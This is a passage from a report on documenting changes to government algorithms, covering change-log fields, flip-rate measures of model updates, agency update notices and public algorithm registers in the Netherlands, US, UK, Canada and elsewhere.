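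The Dutch court might still want more, because an expert working for a student group would need the full list of inputs, the treatment of missing data and the test method, probably in a technical annex. In France the explanation would count as good evidence of control and validation, although the rule on self-revising algorithms might not apply, because caseworkers can override the flags. The city would separately owe an explanation to any student whose payment it delayed.

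### Reasons as a façade

Officials can give a convincing explanation for a decision they made for other reasons. Retraining makes this easier, because small differences in data or settings can produce versions that are about equally accurate but flag different people. A manager who wanted fewer complaints from pensioners before an election could have staff train twenty versions, pick the one that flagged the fewest pensioners, and justify the choice by citing that version's accuracy. The accuracy claim would be true, but it would not explain the choice, because the other nineteen versions would be about as accurate.

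US courts seldom look behind an agency's stated reasons. In *Fox*, the broadcasters argued that the FCC's appeals to "context" disguised unlimited discretion. The majority rejected this, and four of its five justices were untroubled that pressure from Congress had prompted the new policy. Their view is defensible, since an elected government can have both political motives and good reasons for a change. The Supreme Court was stricter in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Commerce Secretary claimed to have added a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law, but the records showed that he had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court concluded that the stated reason was contrived and sent the decision back.

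Even so, stated reasons are worth requiring because outsiders can check them. If the city says more of version 5's flags are correct, an auditor can repeat the test. If it says it considered students, its files should contain that analysis, dated before the launch. In the New York immigration case, ICE swore that its officers weighed each case individually, and Judge Hellerstein could compare that statement with the office's record of decisions. An agency also takes a risk by giving a false reason, because if that reason fails in court, the agency cannot simply substitute a better one.

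However, exposing the manager with twenty versions would take more than checking the accuracy claim. The agency would have to keep a record of every version its staff seriously tested, with the results, and explain why it chose one over others that performed as well.

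## What a change log should contain

A change log is a dated record of each change to a deployed system, including what staff altered, why, who approved it and how the outputs changed. An agency that writes an entry before launch has its reasons on file if anyone sues.

Without a log, information about a model's past performance tends to disappear. *Zeno* (2023), a paper on software for testing models, reports interviews with 18 practitioners, all of whom update their models. Because teams often test inconsistently and with different tools, the performance history is "often fragmented or lost."

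*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores AI companies on disclosure, gives credit for a change log that is "legible to a technical audience." A government's change log also has non-technical readers, so each entry should open with a sentence a claimant can understand, such as "From April 1 we will check more claims from people with irregular pay."

### The fields of an entry

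Each entry needs a permanent code for the system and a version number. The Index asks that a version number always refer to the same, unaltered model. A government should apply this rule to the whole deployed system, because the fictional city can lower its cut-off or rewrite its override procedure without changing the model. If only the model has a version number, claims flagged at a cut-off of 0.80 appear under the same version as claims flagged at 0.75.

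Each entry should give the date and time a change took effect, because claims handled on the same day may have gone through different versions. If offices switch on different days, the entry should give a date for each office.

Staff should record the old and new values of the component they changed. A claimant can see what changed from "cut-off lowered from 0.80 to 0.75," but not from "adjusted sensitivity." ICE could have logged its 2017 change to the detention tool in one line by listing the tool's possible recommendations before and after.

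The reason should come with a prediction of which cases will change. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes that developers declare this before they train a new version and publish a hash, a short code computed from the declaration, so that outsiders can later confirm that nobody has rewritten it to fit the results. Usama and Qadir also tested how well updates to language models stayed within their declared limits. They retrained models with a common method that needs little computing power, aiming to change answers in one subject or under one policy. Only about 7 to 36 percent of the changed answers fell inside the intended area. Most of these tests used multiple-choice questions, so the percentages may not apply to a benefits model. Even so, a prediction takes one sentence to write and makes unexpected effects much easier to spot.

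The entry should name the official who approved the change and give the date of approval. It should also describe the tests, including those on versions the agency rejected. Agencies should list known faults even if they may be tempted to leave them out, because a claimant whom the system has wrongly flagged needs that information most.

Finally, staff should work out how to undo the change before they make it. The entry should state who can order a reversal and what result would trigger one. It should also state what happens to people whose cases the new version has already handled, because restoring the old software does not release a claimant's payment that is still held for review.

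### Two dates for every entry

Correcting a mistake in a log can erase the record of what its keepers believed at the time. The software engineer Martin Fowler gives the example of a company that has an employee's pay recorded as $100 a day. It runs payroll at that rate on February 25, then learns on March 15 that the rate had risen to $211 on February 15. The company now needs its records to show that the rate on February 25 was $211, but also that it believed the rate was $100 when it ran payroll, because that explains the check it sent.

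*Temporal Patterns* (Fowler, 2005) recommends recording two dates with each log entry, when something happened and when the organization recorded it. Staff add new entries instead of overwriting old ones, and the two dates show how the entries relate. *Temporal Versioning* gives a health insurance example: an insurer might deny a claim for birth control pills because it had wrongly recorded the patient as male. The insurer has to correct the error back to the start of the record, but keep the old value to explain the denial.

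Suppose the city plans to replace version 5 of its model with version 6 on April 1, and later finds that one office switched early:

| Recorded | In force | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| March 20 | April 1 | Version 6 replaces version 5 in all offices |
| May 20 | March 27 | Correction: version 6 replaced version 5 in the north office on this date |

The model flags a claim at the north office on March 28, and the claimant later asks which version was responsible. The city answers version 5 on May 1 and version 6 on June 1. With both the original entry and the correction in the log, a tribunal can see that the first answer was an honest mistake and when the city discovered it. If staff had changed April 1 to March 27 in the original entry, the first answer would look careless or dishonest.

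### The flip rate

To measure a change, the city runs the same claims through both versions, compares the results one by one and calculates the flip rate:

flip rate = number of cases with a different output / total number of cases

Researchers call this predictive churn. The city tries both versions on last year's 100,000 claims, of which 2,500 contained an overpayment:

| | Version 5 | Version 6 |
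|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Real overpayments found | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 30% | 30% |
| Accuracy over all claims | 95.5% | 95.5% |

The two versions flag the same number of claims with the same accuracy, but they have only 3,800 flagged claims in common. Version 6 drops 1,200 of the old flags and adds 1,200 new ones, so it treats 2,400 of the 100,000 claims differently, a flip rate of 2.4 percent.

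That percentage sounds small because both versions leave most claims unflagged. But version 6 drops 1,200 of the 5,000 old flags, or 24 percent, so nearly a quarter of the people the city would have checked have been replaced by others. The log should give both percentages.

Accuracy is a poor guide to the flip rate. If one model is right 90 percent of the time and its replacement 91 percent, *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) shows that between 1 and 19 percent of the outputs may have changed. The figure is 1 percent if the new model keeps every correct answer and fixes a few errors, and 19 percent if it fixes all the old errors and makes entirely new ones. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that the flip rate can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates. Each of the city's versions is wrong on 4.5 percent of claims, so the flip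 rate could have been as high as 9 percent without any change in accuracy.

When Usama and Qadir retrained two language models on medical or legal material, accuracy on other subjects changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, but 7 to 13 percent of the answers on those subjects switched between right and wrong.

### Negative flips

A flip can help or harm. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips. For the city, a negative flip is either a real overpayment that only version 5 caught or a correct claim that only version 6 flags. If there are 300 of the former and 900 of the latter, the negative flip rate is 1,200 / 100,000, or 1.2 percent. Accuracy stays the same because an equal number of claims flip the other way. But the 900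 people whose correct claims now go to review are worse off, even though version 6 spares 900 others.

Some researchers use a different denominator, so the log should state which one it uses. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide only by the cases the old model got right. That makes little difference here (1.26 percent), but would double the rate for a model that had been right half the time. They studied real releases of open language models, including one in which the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal and the new one chose the howler monkey. They also looked for signs, such as low confidence, that would predict which answers would go wrong. No sign worked best across all tasks and updates, so an agency should compare the versions rather than rely on a single sign.

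Someone has to check which version was right, but only for the claims where the two disagree. When two versions give the same output, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases don't affect the difference in their accuracy (Balachandran, 2026, *Pay Only for Disagreement*). The city can therefore compare its versions by checking 2,400 claims instead of 100,000, and caseworkers will already have reviewed many of the 1,200 that only version 5 flagged. Checking a random sample of the disagreements can reduce the work further. In Balachandran's experiments, updates that needed human checks took a median of 327 checks, compared with 2,906 when the checks were spread over all cases.

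The flip rate also limits how much an update can reduce overall accuracy. If 2.4 percent of outputs change, accuracy can't fall by more than 2.4 points. But this limit applies only to overall accuracy, and the losses may fall mostly on one group.

### Which groups lose

In *Model ChangeLists*, Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied six updates to commercial AI services, three that label images and three that answer questions. Five of the six updates improved the overall score, but the researchers also found 63 groups of similar inputs on which performance became significantly worse. Google's image service, for example, became 17.7 percentage points less accurate at recognizing people in black-and-white photos. OpenAI's GPT-3 improved on average after its update, giving better answers to 21.2 percent of the test questions, but it gave worse answers to 14 percent.

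Companies told their customers little about this. Microsoft's note for one update mentioned only "general performance and AI quality improvements." Eyuboglu and colleagues propose publishing a ChangeList, an interactive report on the groups of cases for which a model has improved or worsened. Software looks for clusters of cases where the old and new versions perform differently. People then work out what the cases in each cluster have in common and check a sample, since a cluster that looks like "historic photos" may contain something else. Users can search the list for the groups that matter to them.

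A benefits agency should compare the obvious groups, such as pensioners and students, every time. The automatic search can find differences in groups that nobody thought of, but it will also find some that arose by chance. The agency should confirm a finding on fresh claims before publishing it as a fact about the model.

### The finished entry

The city's entry for version 6 might look like this:

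| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | From April 1 we will select different claims for review, including more from people with irregular pay. |
| System and version | BEN-014, version 6 (replaces version 5) |
| In force | April 1, 6:00 a.m., all offices |
| Recorded | March 20 |
| Component | Model weights and one input: monthly earnings replace weekly earnings. The cut-off stays at 0.75. |
| Reason | The tax office will stop supplying weekly earnings on March 31. Without them, version 5 found only 1,100 overpayments in our test. |
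| Expected to affect | Claims from people with earnings |
| Approved by | M. Ortiz, head of benefits, March 18 |
| Tests | We ran last year's 100,000 claims through both versions and checked all 2,400 on which they disagreed. We rejected two other candidates (results attached). |
| Overall effect | Each version flags 5,000 claims and finds 1,500 overpayments; 3,800 flags are the same. Flip rate 2.4%; 24% of old flags replaced; negative flip rate 1.2% of all claims. |
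| Known faults | Version 6 tends to mistake a month of extra shifts for an error. Of its 500 new flags on people with irregular pay, 440 were on correct claims. |
| How to undo | We cannot restore version 5, because its weekly data will have ended. If more than 85% of flags on irregular pay prove wrong in any month, the head of benefits will stop flagging those claims and release the ones still waiting. |

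It would also include the effect on each group:

| Claimants | Claims | Flags, version 5 | Flags, version 6 | Flags dropped | Flags added | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular pay | 10,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 6.0% |
| Regular pay | 50,000 | 3,400 | 3,000 | 900 | 500 | 2.8% |
| No earnings | 40,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 1.0% |
| All | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2.4% |

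People with irregular pay now have a 10 percent chance of a review, up from 6 percent. That is the most important fact in the entry, and readers could not learn it from the total number of flags or the overall flip rate. For people with no earnings, the number of flags stays the same, but 400 claims have switched. The city did not expect the change to affect this group, so staff should find out before launch why it did.

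This entry is too long for a small correction. The city could record the identifiers, dates, component, reason and flip rate for every change, and add the rest when the flip rate for any group passes a set level.

### What differs for a chatbot

A benefits model gives the same claim the same score every time, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time because language models usually choose each word partly at random, a process called sampling. Suppose the city's chatbot advises a certain kind of claimant to apply in nine out of ten answers. If staff ask the question twice, the advice will differ 18 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), and a simple flip rate would count this as change even though nobody has changed anything.

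Staff can switch off random sampling for the test, as Sheng and Lu did, but the public would still receive sampled answers. Answers may also still vary with sampling off, because computers process questions in batches and the makeup of a batch slightly alters the arithmetic. Usama and Qadir found that regrouping the batches changed the substance of 11 to 21 percent of an unchanged model's replies in open-ended chat. None of the updates they tested could meet their standard for such conversations.

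A better method is to ask a fixed set of questions many times. The city could collect 200 questions that claimants have asked and put each one to both versions 20 times. Staff would mark the answers against a checklist that includes whether the chatbot gives the correct income limit and whether it suggests applying. If the old version suggests applying in 18 of 20 answers and the new one in 7, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The city should also compare two sets of answers from the old version to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed. If staff add questions later, they need to put them to both versions to keep the results comparable.

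If someone has edited the system prompt, the log can show the old and new instructions side by side:

| Until May 3 | From May 4 |
|---|---|
| If a user gives their income and rent, estimate what they might receive. Explain that only a caseworker can decide. | Do not estimate what a user might receive. Direct them to the application form. |

Anyone can see from this entry that the chatbot has stopped giving estimates. A summary such as "improved the reliability of answers" could describe the same edit but hide its main effect. The city should also link to the complete prompts, because an instruction's effect can depend on the text around it.

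A change log entry needs the model's version, a list of changed documents and the results from a fixed set of questions, as well as the prompt, because the prompt alone isn't enough to predict behavior. A newer model may follow the same instruction more strictly, and replacing a guidance document can change an answer even when the prompt stays the same.

### The Weather Service's notices

The US National Weather Service publishes notices with several of these fields when it changes its forecast models. Under its *National Public Information Statements and Service Change Notices* (2024), each notice has a number and names the official who issued it. Changes that require no action from users need no minimum warning, while others need 30 days, 75 days or six months, depending on how disruptive they are. An office that can't give enough warning must apply for a waiver and explain how the shorter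 period benefits users. Being short-staffed doesn't count as a reason. Urgent changes that affect life or property are exempt.

A corrected notice keeps its original number and begins with what has changed. For example, Michaud (2025) announced in National Weather Service notice 25-80, *Implementation of the Domestic Aviation Forecast System (DAFS) v1.0*, that the system would start on December 18, 2025. In March 2026, Michaud (2026) reissued the notice with the same title and number, and an opening line that gave the new date of March 30. The agency keeps its notices on a public page, sorted by year.

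The service also uses these notices for its Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System, which learns from past weather instead of calculating the physics. *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (Michaud, 2026) lists three changes. Developers replaced the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. They trained the model further on four years of recent data and changed how it learns to forecast several steps ahead. Michaud expects better forecasts of rain and tropical cyclone intensity, and less blurring at long range.

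This notice is clear about what changed and why, but it has no test results, known faults or instructions for returning to the previous version. The service also issued it late, at 3:20 p.m. Eastern time on July 27, 2026, more than seven hours after the nominal start of the first forecast it applied to. The rules may allow this if users didn't need to do anything, but they generally require 30 days' notice for a new algorithm that affects a model's output, and the notice mentions no waiver.

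The service has done much better with its traditional physics-based model. In *Upgrade NCEP Global Forecast Systems (GFS) to v16*, Farrar (2021) described the changes to each component and the tests on weather since May 2019 and part of the 2018 hurricane season, linked to the full evaluations, and warned users that some forecasts would arrive up to 11 minutes later. But the notice listed only areas in which the forecasts had improved, so readers had to search the evaluations for any that had become worse.

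Some information missing from the AI notice is available elsewhere. *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (Levit, 2026) announced public web pages that compare the AI models' forecasts with observations. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, which reprints a December 2025 release from the service's parent agency, acknowledged the main fault of version 1.0, which was that it had made forecasts of tropical cyclone intensity worse.

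However, the agency's *Change Log* has an entry for December 2025 that credits version 1.0 with significantly better hurricane intensity forecasts, thanks partly to a new loss function. Michaud presents what appears to be the same improvement as new in version 1.1. Someone may have added the passage to the older entry after the July upgrade, or one of the accounts may be wrong. Readers can't tell which, because the entry has only one date.

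### The EPA's bulletins for an air pollution model

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes more precise records for AERMOD, a model that estimates how pollution spreads from sources such as factories and roads. Regulators rely on AERMOD, although it isn't a learning system, and an error in its results can affect what a company may build or what its neighbors breathe. The latest bulletin, EPA's *Model Change Bulletin (MCB) 19* (2026), covers 18 bug fixes and 5 enhancements, and lists the pollutants and types of source each one affects. For instance, one fix prevents negative concentrations of nitric oxide and applies only to calculations of nitrogen dioxide.

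EPA explains in *Model Change Bulletin (MCB) 11* that a bug could have produced wrong results for chimneys with caps but not for horizontal ones. A company with old results can use this to tell whether it needs to redo them. Whenever a benefits agency corrects a fault, it should likewise state which past decisions the fault may have affected.

AERMOD's version numbers contain a date. Version 26135 refers to the 135th day of 2026, May 15, but EPA didn't release it until July 9, when Tillerson (2026), in *Release of the regulatory AERMOD Modeling System*, announced that it replaced version 24142. EPA's *Model Change Bulletin (MCB) 18* (2024) dates that earlier version May 21, 2024, but the memo releasing it is from November 20. Anyone who took the version number for the date in force would have been wrong by about eight weeks for the new version and six months for the old one. Tillerson's memo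 avoids this confusion by giving the old and new version of each program. It also notes that one supporting program was not part of the update and that another still produces the same hourly wind data.

The agency has also kept a public list of known bugs, according to a 2022 copy of EPA's *AERMOD Modeling System* page. Its bulletins don't normally state how much a fix changes the results, which would be a serious omission in a benefits agency's log. The omission matters less for AERMOD because EPA publishes the code and test cases, so a company can model its own factory in both versions and measure the difference. A claimant can't do that with the city's model and has to rely on the figures the city publishes.

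## How algorithm registers record changes

A change log is little use to people who don't know that the system exists. Governments publish algorithm registers partly to tell them.

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first city registers in September 2020, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026), but a Dutch government article, *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (Digital Government, 2026), gives the year as 2019. By 2024, researchers had counted 69 active public registers worldwide. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five require disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems.

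### What the main registers require

A register entry describes a system at one moment. To use it to track changes, readers need to know when officials must revise it, what happens to the old text, whether retired systems stay on the list, and who checks the entries. The main registers cover these points unevenly.

| Register | Who enters systems | What an entry shows about change |
|---|---|---|
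| Netherlands | Each public body, for its own systems | Date and time of the last edit; whether the system is in use |
| UK | Central government departments, compulsory since 2024 | Stage of development or use |
| Canada | Federal institutions | Status and a date |
| United States | Federal agencies, at least once a year | Stage, including retirement |
| EU database (not yet in force) | Providers of high-risk systems and public bodies that use them | Current status |
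| Germany's federal AI marketplace | Public bodies, voluntarily | Dates when use began and ended |

The Dutch national register opened in December 2022 and absorbed Amsterdam's on January 1, 2025. Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,034 entries in July 2025 and 1,421 in April 2026. Public bodies are responsible for drawing up and managing their own entries, according to Algorithm Register's *Participate*. Some set themselves deadlines for listing systems. The Ministry of Economic Affairs, for example, aimed to register all its high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, and it enters new ones directly, according to a parliamentary paper in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications site. These deadlines don't cover revising an entry after a system changes.

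The public list on the Algorithm Register shows when somebody last edited each entry, to the minute. For example, the entry for a tool that helps the health inspectorate decide which new care providers to look at first last changed at 8:38 on April 16, 2026. That time refers only to the description, so the inspectorate could have altered the tool months earlier, or somebody could have just corrected a spelling mistake. According to Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024), the register's software has also saved a draft whenever an editor saves an entry since May 2024, so that editors can go back to an earlier version. Much of the material for a public version history should therefore already exist.

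The UK launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing algorithmic tools, in 2021. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) found 133 UK records in the summer of 2026, with almost every field filled in. This high rate measures completeness at only one date. If a department filled in every field in 2024 and retrained its model in 2025 without updating the record, the record would still count as 100 percent complete.

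The EU database for high-risk systems will have the firmest legal basis. The AI Act requires both providers and the public bodies that use these systems to register them and keep the information up to date, but it sets no deadline for updates. Regulators will be able to fine a provider that fails to register, while each member state decides how far regulators may fine public bodies. The database was not publicly available when Peljto and colleagues looked for it in February 2026.

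Instead of a register, Australia asks each agency for something simpler, a short statement about its use of AI. In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) found statements from 101 agencies in November 2025 and none from another 72. About 98 percent of the statements gave a publication date, an update schedule or something similar, so readers can usually judge how old they are. But each statement covers a whole agency, and the median length is 498 words, so an agency could retrain a model or lower a cut-off without having to change its statement.

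### Following US systems through three inventories

The best evidence on how entries change comes from the United States, where the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has published a combined federal AI inventory for 2023, 2024 and 2025. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) tried to follow individual systems through all three.

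The inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. The number of fields per entry rose from 10 to 62, then fell to 36. To compare the releases, the researchers first had to work out which entries described the same system. This would have taken seconds if every system had a persistent identifier, a code that stays the same across renamings and yearly releases. But the 2024 file has no column for identifiers, the 2023 and 2025 files use different formats, and 704 entries in the 2025 file have no code. As a result, the researchers could not link any entries by identifier.

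They matched titles instead. Where two titles within an agency were identical, or one began with the other, software linked the entries automatically. For the rest, it gave each possible pair a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.72 × similarity of titles + 0.20 × similarity of descriptions + 0.08 × similarity of bureaus

The software then proposed the best set of pairs, and one of the researchers reviewed those that scored at least 0.48 and passed a further similarity check. The reviewer had to judge whether each pair was the same system. They accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90", which scored 0.51, but rejected "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored 0.48.

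The researchers linked 1,332 entries from 2024 to entries from 2025, and could follow 150 systems through all three years. The other 801 entries from 2024, more than a third, have no known successor. Some of these systems probably ended, while others may have changed names or merged into larger entries. A member of the public trying to follow one of them would face the same difficulty and would not have the researchers' software.

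An empty cell in 2025 might mean that the agency had stopped answering a question, or that it no longer had to. The researchers therefore worked out which questions agencies had to answer for each entry in each year, and compared answers only where the rules required one in both years. For 548 of the 1,332 linked systems, agencies had to report in both years how they had obtained the system, but for only 26 did they have to report on an impact assessment both times.

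### When the questions change

OMB rewrote the questionnaire between 2024 and 2025, after a new administration replaced the memo it was based on. It dropped a question about whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, which more than 60 percent of responses had answered no. It also dropped a question about whether documentation, such as the system's performance figures, was available for review within the agency. In 2024, only 17 percent of entries had reported complete documentation. The 2025 file still lists retired systems but no longer gives their retirement dates, so someone who received a decision last spring may not be able to tell whether the system was still running then.

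Agencies now report common commercial products in a separate file, where each agency says once whether it uses them for tasks like summarizing long reports. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. They did not have to say what data Copilot handles or who checks its output, so some of the most widely used AI in the federal government has no entry of its own.

Some of the revisions improved the inventory. Where agencies had to name the system's developer, blank answers fell from about a fifth of entries to under 3 percent. Officials may also skip some fields when a questionnaire has 62 of them. But a higher response rate can hide a loss of detail. In 2023, when agencies described their techniques in their own words, they named one in 44 percent of entries. In 2025 they did so in 99 percent, because officials could pick from a list. An agency that might once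 have written "regression" now ticks "classical machine learning," which covers many methods.

OMB published no record of these revisions alongside the answers, which is a problem for anyone tracking a system. A reader who sees that an entry no longer mentions human involvement could reasonably conclude that the agency had removed the human.

### When a new category switches off the duties

In 2024 agencies had to label a system "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for decisions that significantly affected people's rights or safety. In 2025 OMB merged the two labels into one, "high-impact," defined by the same kinds of effects. Agencies have to answer questions about testing, monitoring, staff training and appeals only for deployed high-impact systems.

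Das and colleagues linked 272 systems that had carried one or both of the old labels. Of these, 228 became high-impact and 44, about one in six, did not. Agencies classified 16 of the 44 as "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact," which requires a written justification. They classified the other 28 simply as not high-impact, which requires none, and they gave none for 18 of them, including all those at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

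Across the whole 2025 inventory, 109 entries in the "presumed" category had a written justification, but these contained only 69 different texts. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its justifications, restating the definition of high-impact and asserting that the system doesn't meet it. One of the 32 was for LexisNexis Accurint, which the department had called rights-impacting in 2024. It described the system's outputs identically in both years. The department had left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024, and after the reclassification it no longer had to answer.

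Agencies may have been overcautious in 2024, and some of these systems may deserve the lower category. Thirteen systems that had carried neither old label moved in the other direction and became high-impact. But the definitions had barely changed, so readers should be able to find out what led to the reclassifications. Even offices within the Justice Department sometimes disagreed. PATTERN, the tool that scores federal prisoners' risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not.

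### When new answers replace old ones

Even where the question and the category stayed the same, agencies rewrote many of their answers. For four of the questions required in both years, the Justice Department supplied 89 percent of the answers that were new in 2025, and VA accounted for 84 percent of those that disappeared. Whether an entry became more informative thus depended mainly on which department had filled in the form. An overall count of blanks would have combined the two departments and suggested modest progress everywhere.

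A register entry can lose much of its detail from one year to the next, as happened with VA's Care Assessment Needs Score, which concerns patients' need for care. In 2024 VA listed the data behind the score, including medical conditions, laboratory results and social history. It named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as features of the model, and said that the system involved no personally identifiable information. In 2025 VA left the questions about data, demographic features and personally identifiable information blank. There is no sign that the score itself had changed.

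The entry for the Hurricane Score is more troubling than VA's blank fields, where readers can at least see that information is missing. The Department of Homeland Security used this score to help decide how strictly to supervise people in immigration cases, so an inaccurate score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements.

| | 2024 entry | 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of error | False positives and bias | False positives |
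| Demographic features | Include country of origin | Omit country of origin |
| Contesting the outcome | An established fallback and escalation process | The law precludes an appeal |

In 2025 the department also added that the score was "one of many factors." It explained none of these revisions. The two entries don't show whether it removed country of origin from the model or only from the description. Removing it from the model would have changed the scores of people from some countries, a behavioral change that could matter a great deal to them. If only the description changed, the scores stayed the same and the public lost an important fact about how the department calculates them. The answer on appeals is just as ambiguous, since the department may have abolished a process, discovered that it had never been lawful, or interpreted the question differently.

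Other revisions have a similar problem. The Interior Department changed its answers from yes to no on whether 52 systems had the security approval that federal information systems need. VA had compared Nediser, a radiology tool, to a trainee doctor who drafts reports for a senior doctor to review. A year later it said only that the tool "always requires human in the loop," without mentioning the human's expertise.

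Das and colleagues used OMB's combined files from April 2026, so some gaps may be late answers. They note that VA later completed its risk management answers for most of its systems and moved the rest to categories that no longer required them. In July 2026 Homeland Security updated its inventory and retired four systems, including the Hurricane Score. But OMB's file had no way to mark an answer as pending, so readers could not tell a late answer from a refusal. Because the study relies entirely on what agencies wrote, it can show that their accounts changed without explanation but not how often the systems changed too.

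### Evidence from other countries

The German audit by Peljto and colleagues shows that outsiders may be able to learn little about a register's update rules. The audit used Lorenz's 2025 proposal for a national register as a checklist. Under that proposal, agencies would have to list a system within two weeks of launch, update its entry after any substantial change, and make a final update within four weeks after the system ends. They would also get a reminder every four months to check the entry. The register would store two dates for each piece of information, like the change log described earlier.

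An audit by Peljto and colleagues compared two existing platforms with this. One is the federal government's "marketplace of AI opportunities," which in May 2026 listed 115 systems in use and another 205 that agencies were planning or winding down. The other, Plattform Lernende Systeme, mainly promotes AI research and industry. Neither publishes any update duties, and the researchers could not tell whether either keeps earlier versions of its entries. Das and colleagues overstate the audit's findings when they cite it as showing that the platforms neither require updates nor keep old versions. The audit rated the update rules "no access," a label for things outsiders cannot check. The difference matters little to a claimant, who cannot use a version history that only staff can see.

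Das and Guha compared 8,368 records from registers and international collections covering 72 countries, and reduced the different forms to 23 common fields. Every source listed a system's name and the organization responsible for it, and most listed the system's stage. Only the Dutch and US registers had a field for risks, and only the US inventory had one for how to appeal.

The American failures look less serious given how much information the US inventory required. It covered 21 of the 23 fields, but on average agencies had completed only 55 percent of what it required, the lowest rate in the comparison. Argentina's register was 100 percent complete but covered only five fields, so a ranking by completeness would favor governments that require less information. The change in the Hurricane Score's entry was noticeable only because the US form had a question about appeals. If a register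 has no such question, an agency can abolish appeals without making its entry inaccurate.

Readers also cannot easily check one list against another. The UK's 133 records and a European catalog's 135 UK records had only six confirmed matches. The lists probably use different definitions, and the matching may have missed some pairs, but many systems that disappear from one list will never have been on the other.

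Canada's first federal AI register, published in November 2025, covers 409 systems in 42 institutions. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read the whole register for *Bureaucratic Silences*. About 86 percent of the systems are for government employees, and the entries mostly describe what the technology does and how much time it should save. They seldom explain how employees learn to use it or when employees should distrust it. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, which flags high-risk travelers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review matches. The agency could therefore make overriding a match much harder without needing to revise the entry.

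The Canadian researchers also looked for Chinook, a tool that immigration officials use when processing visa and permit applications and that lawyers and academics have criticized for years. They found no system of that name. The immigration department may have left it out or described it under another name. Either way, applicants who had heard of Chinook could not use the register to learn whether it had changed. The government plans to replace this first edition with a second by the end of 2026. Das and colleagues expect the problems they found in the US inventory to recur unless the register includes permanent codes for the systems or a record of revised fields.

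A register entry can report that a system was assessed without showing whether the assessment covers the version in use. In a Dutch study, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) showed one city's entry for a welfare tool called Avola to staff from civil society groups and municipal ombudsmen, who handle complaints against the city. Avola applies the written rules on eligibility and gives caseworkers a recommendation. The entry said that the city had assessed the tool's effects on privacy and fundamental rights. Staff from the civil society groups asked when the city had done this, whether it had done it more than once, and whether the results still applied to the version then in use, but they could not tell from the entry. This is a serious gap for a tool that encodes welfare law, since every change in the law may require new rules in the software.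 The study had only eight participants and covered one tool, so it can't show how common the problem is, but any register that records assessments as a simple "yes" will have it.

### Whether registers do any good

Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen made the best-known case against registers in *Dutch Comfort* (2022). According to Peljto and colleagues, Cath and Jansen observed that Amsterdam and Helsinki had listed mostly uncontroversial uses of AI and left out sensitive ones such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. They warned that enthusiasm for such lists could produce "ethics theater," in which a government appears open without exposing anything that matters. The German audit likewise found that federal police bodies had listed no systems, despite credible reports that law enforcement uses AI.

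This criticism is stronger when a system has changed. Readers will assume that a register entry describes the current version. If it describes last year's version, they may be worse off than with no entry, because someone who finds no entry knows to ask. An ombudsman's employee in the Avola study said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power."

Esther Nieuwenhuizen's 2024 study of Dutch registers also found that the information was of limited use to watchdogs. More than half of municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5 percent of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. But completing an entry made officials consider whether the system was justified, what law allowed it and how they were managing its risks. Nieuwenhuizen called this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise." Lisette Kalshoven, an Amsterdam official, similarly told Digital Government that openness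 makes an organization "stay critical" of its own algorithms.

The two positions are compatible because Cath and Jansen were writing about what the public gets from a register, while Nieuwenhuizen found a benefit inside the agency. If officials think harder about a system when they have to describe it, requiring them to describe it again after a change should make them think again. If agencies have to file an entry only at launch, they get this benefit once, when they know least about how the system behaves in use.

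Dutch officials present public trust as one of the main reasons for having a register, but Digital Government includes no measurements showing that trust has risen. The interior ministry wants 1,600 entries by the end of 2026 and has asked the state's audit service to examine how consistently public bodies complete them. The audit could be more useful than the target, because an agency can raise the number of entries while old ones go out of date, and auditors could compare a sample of entries with the systems in use.

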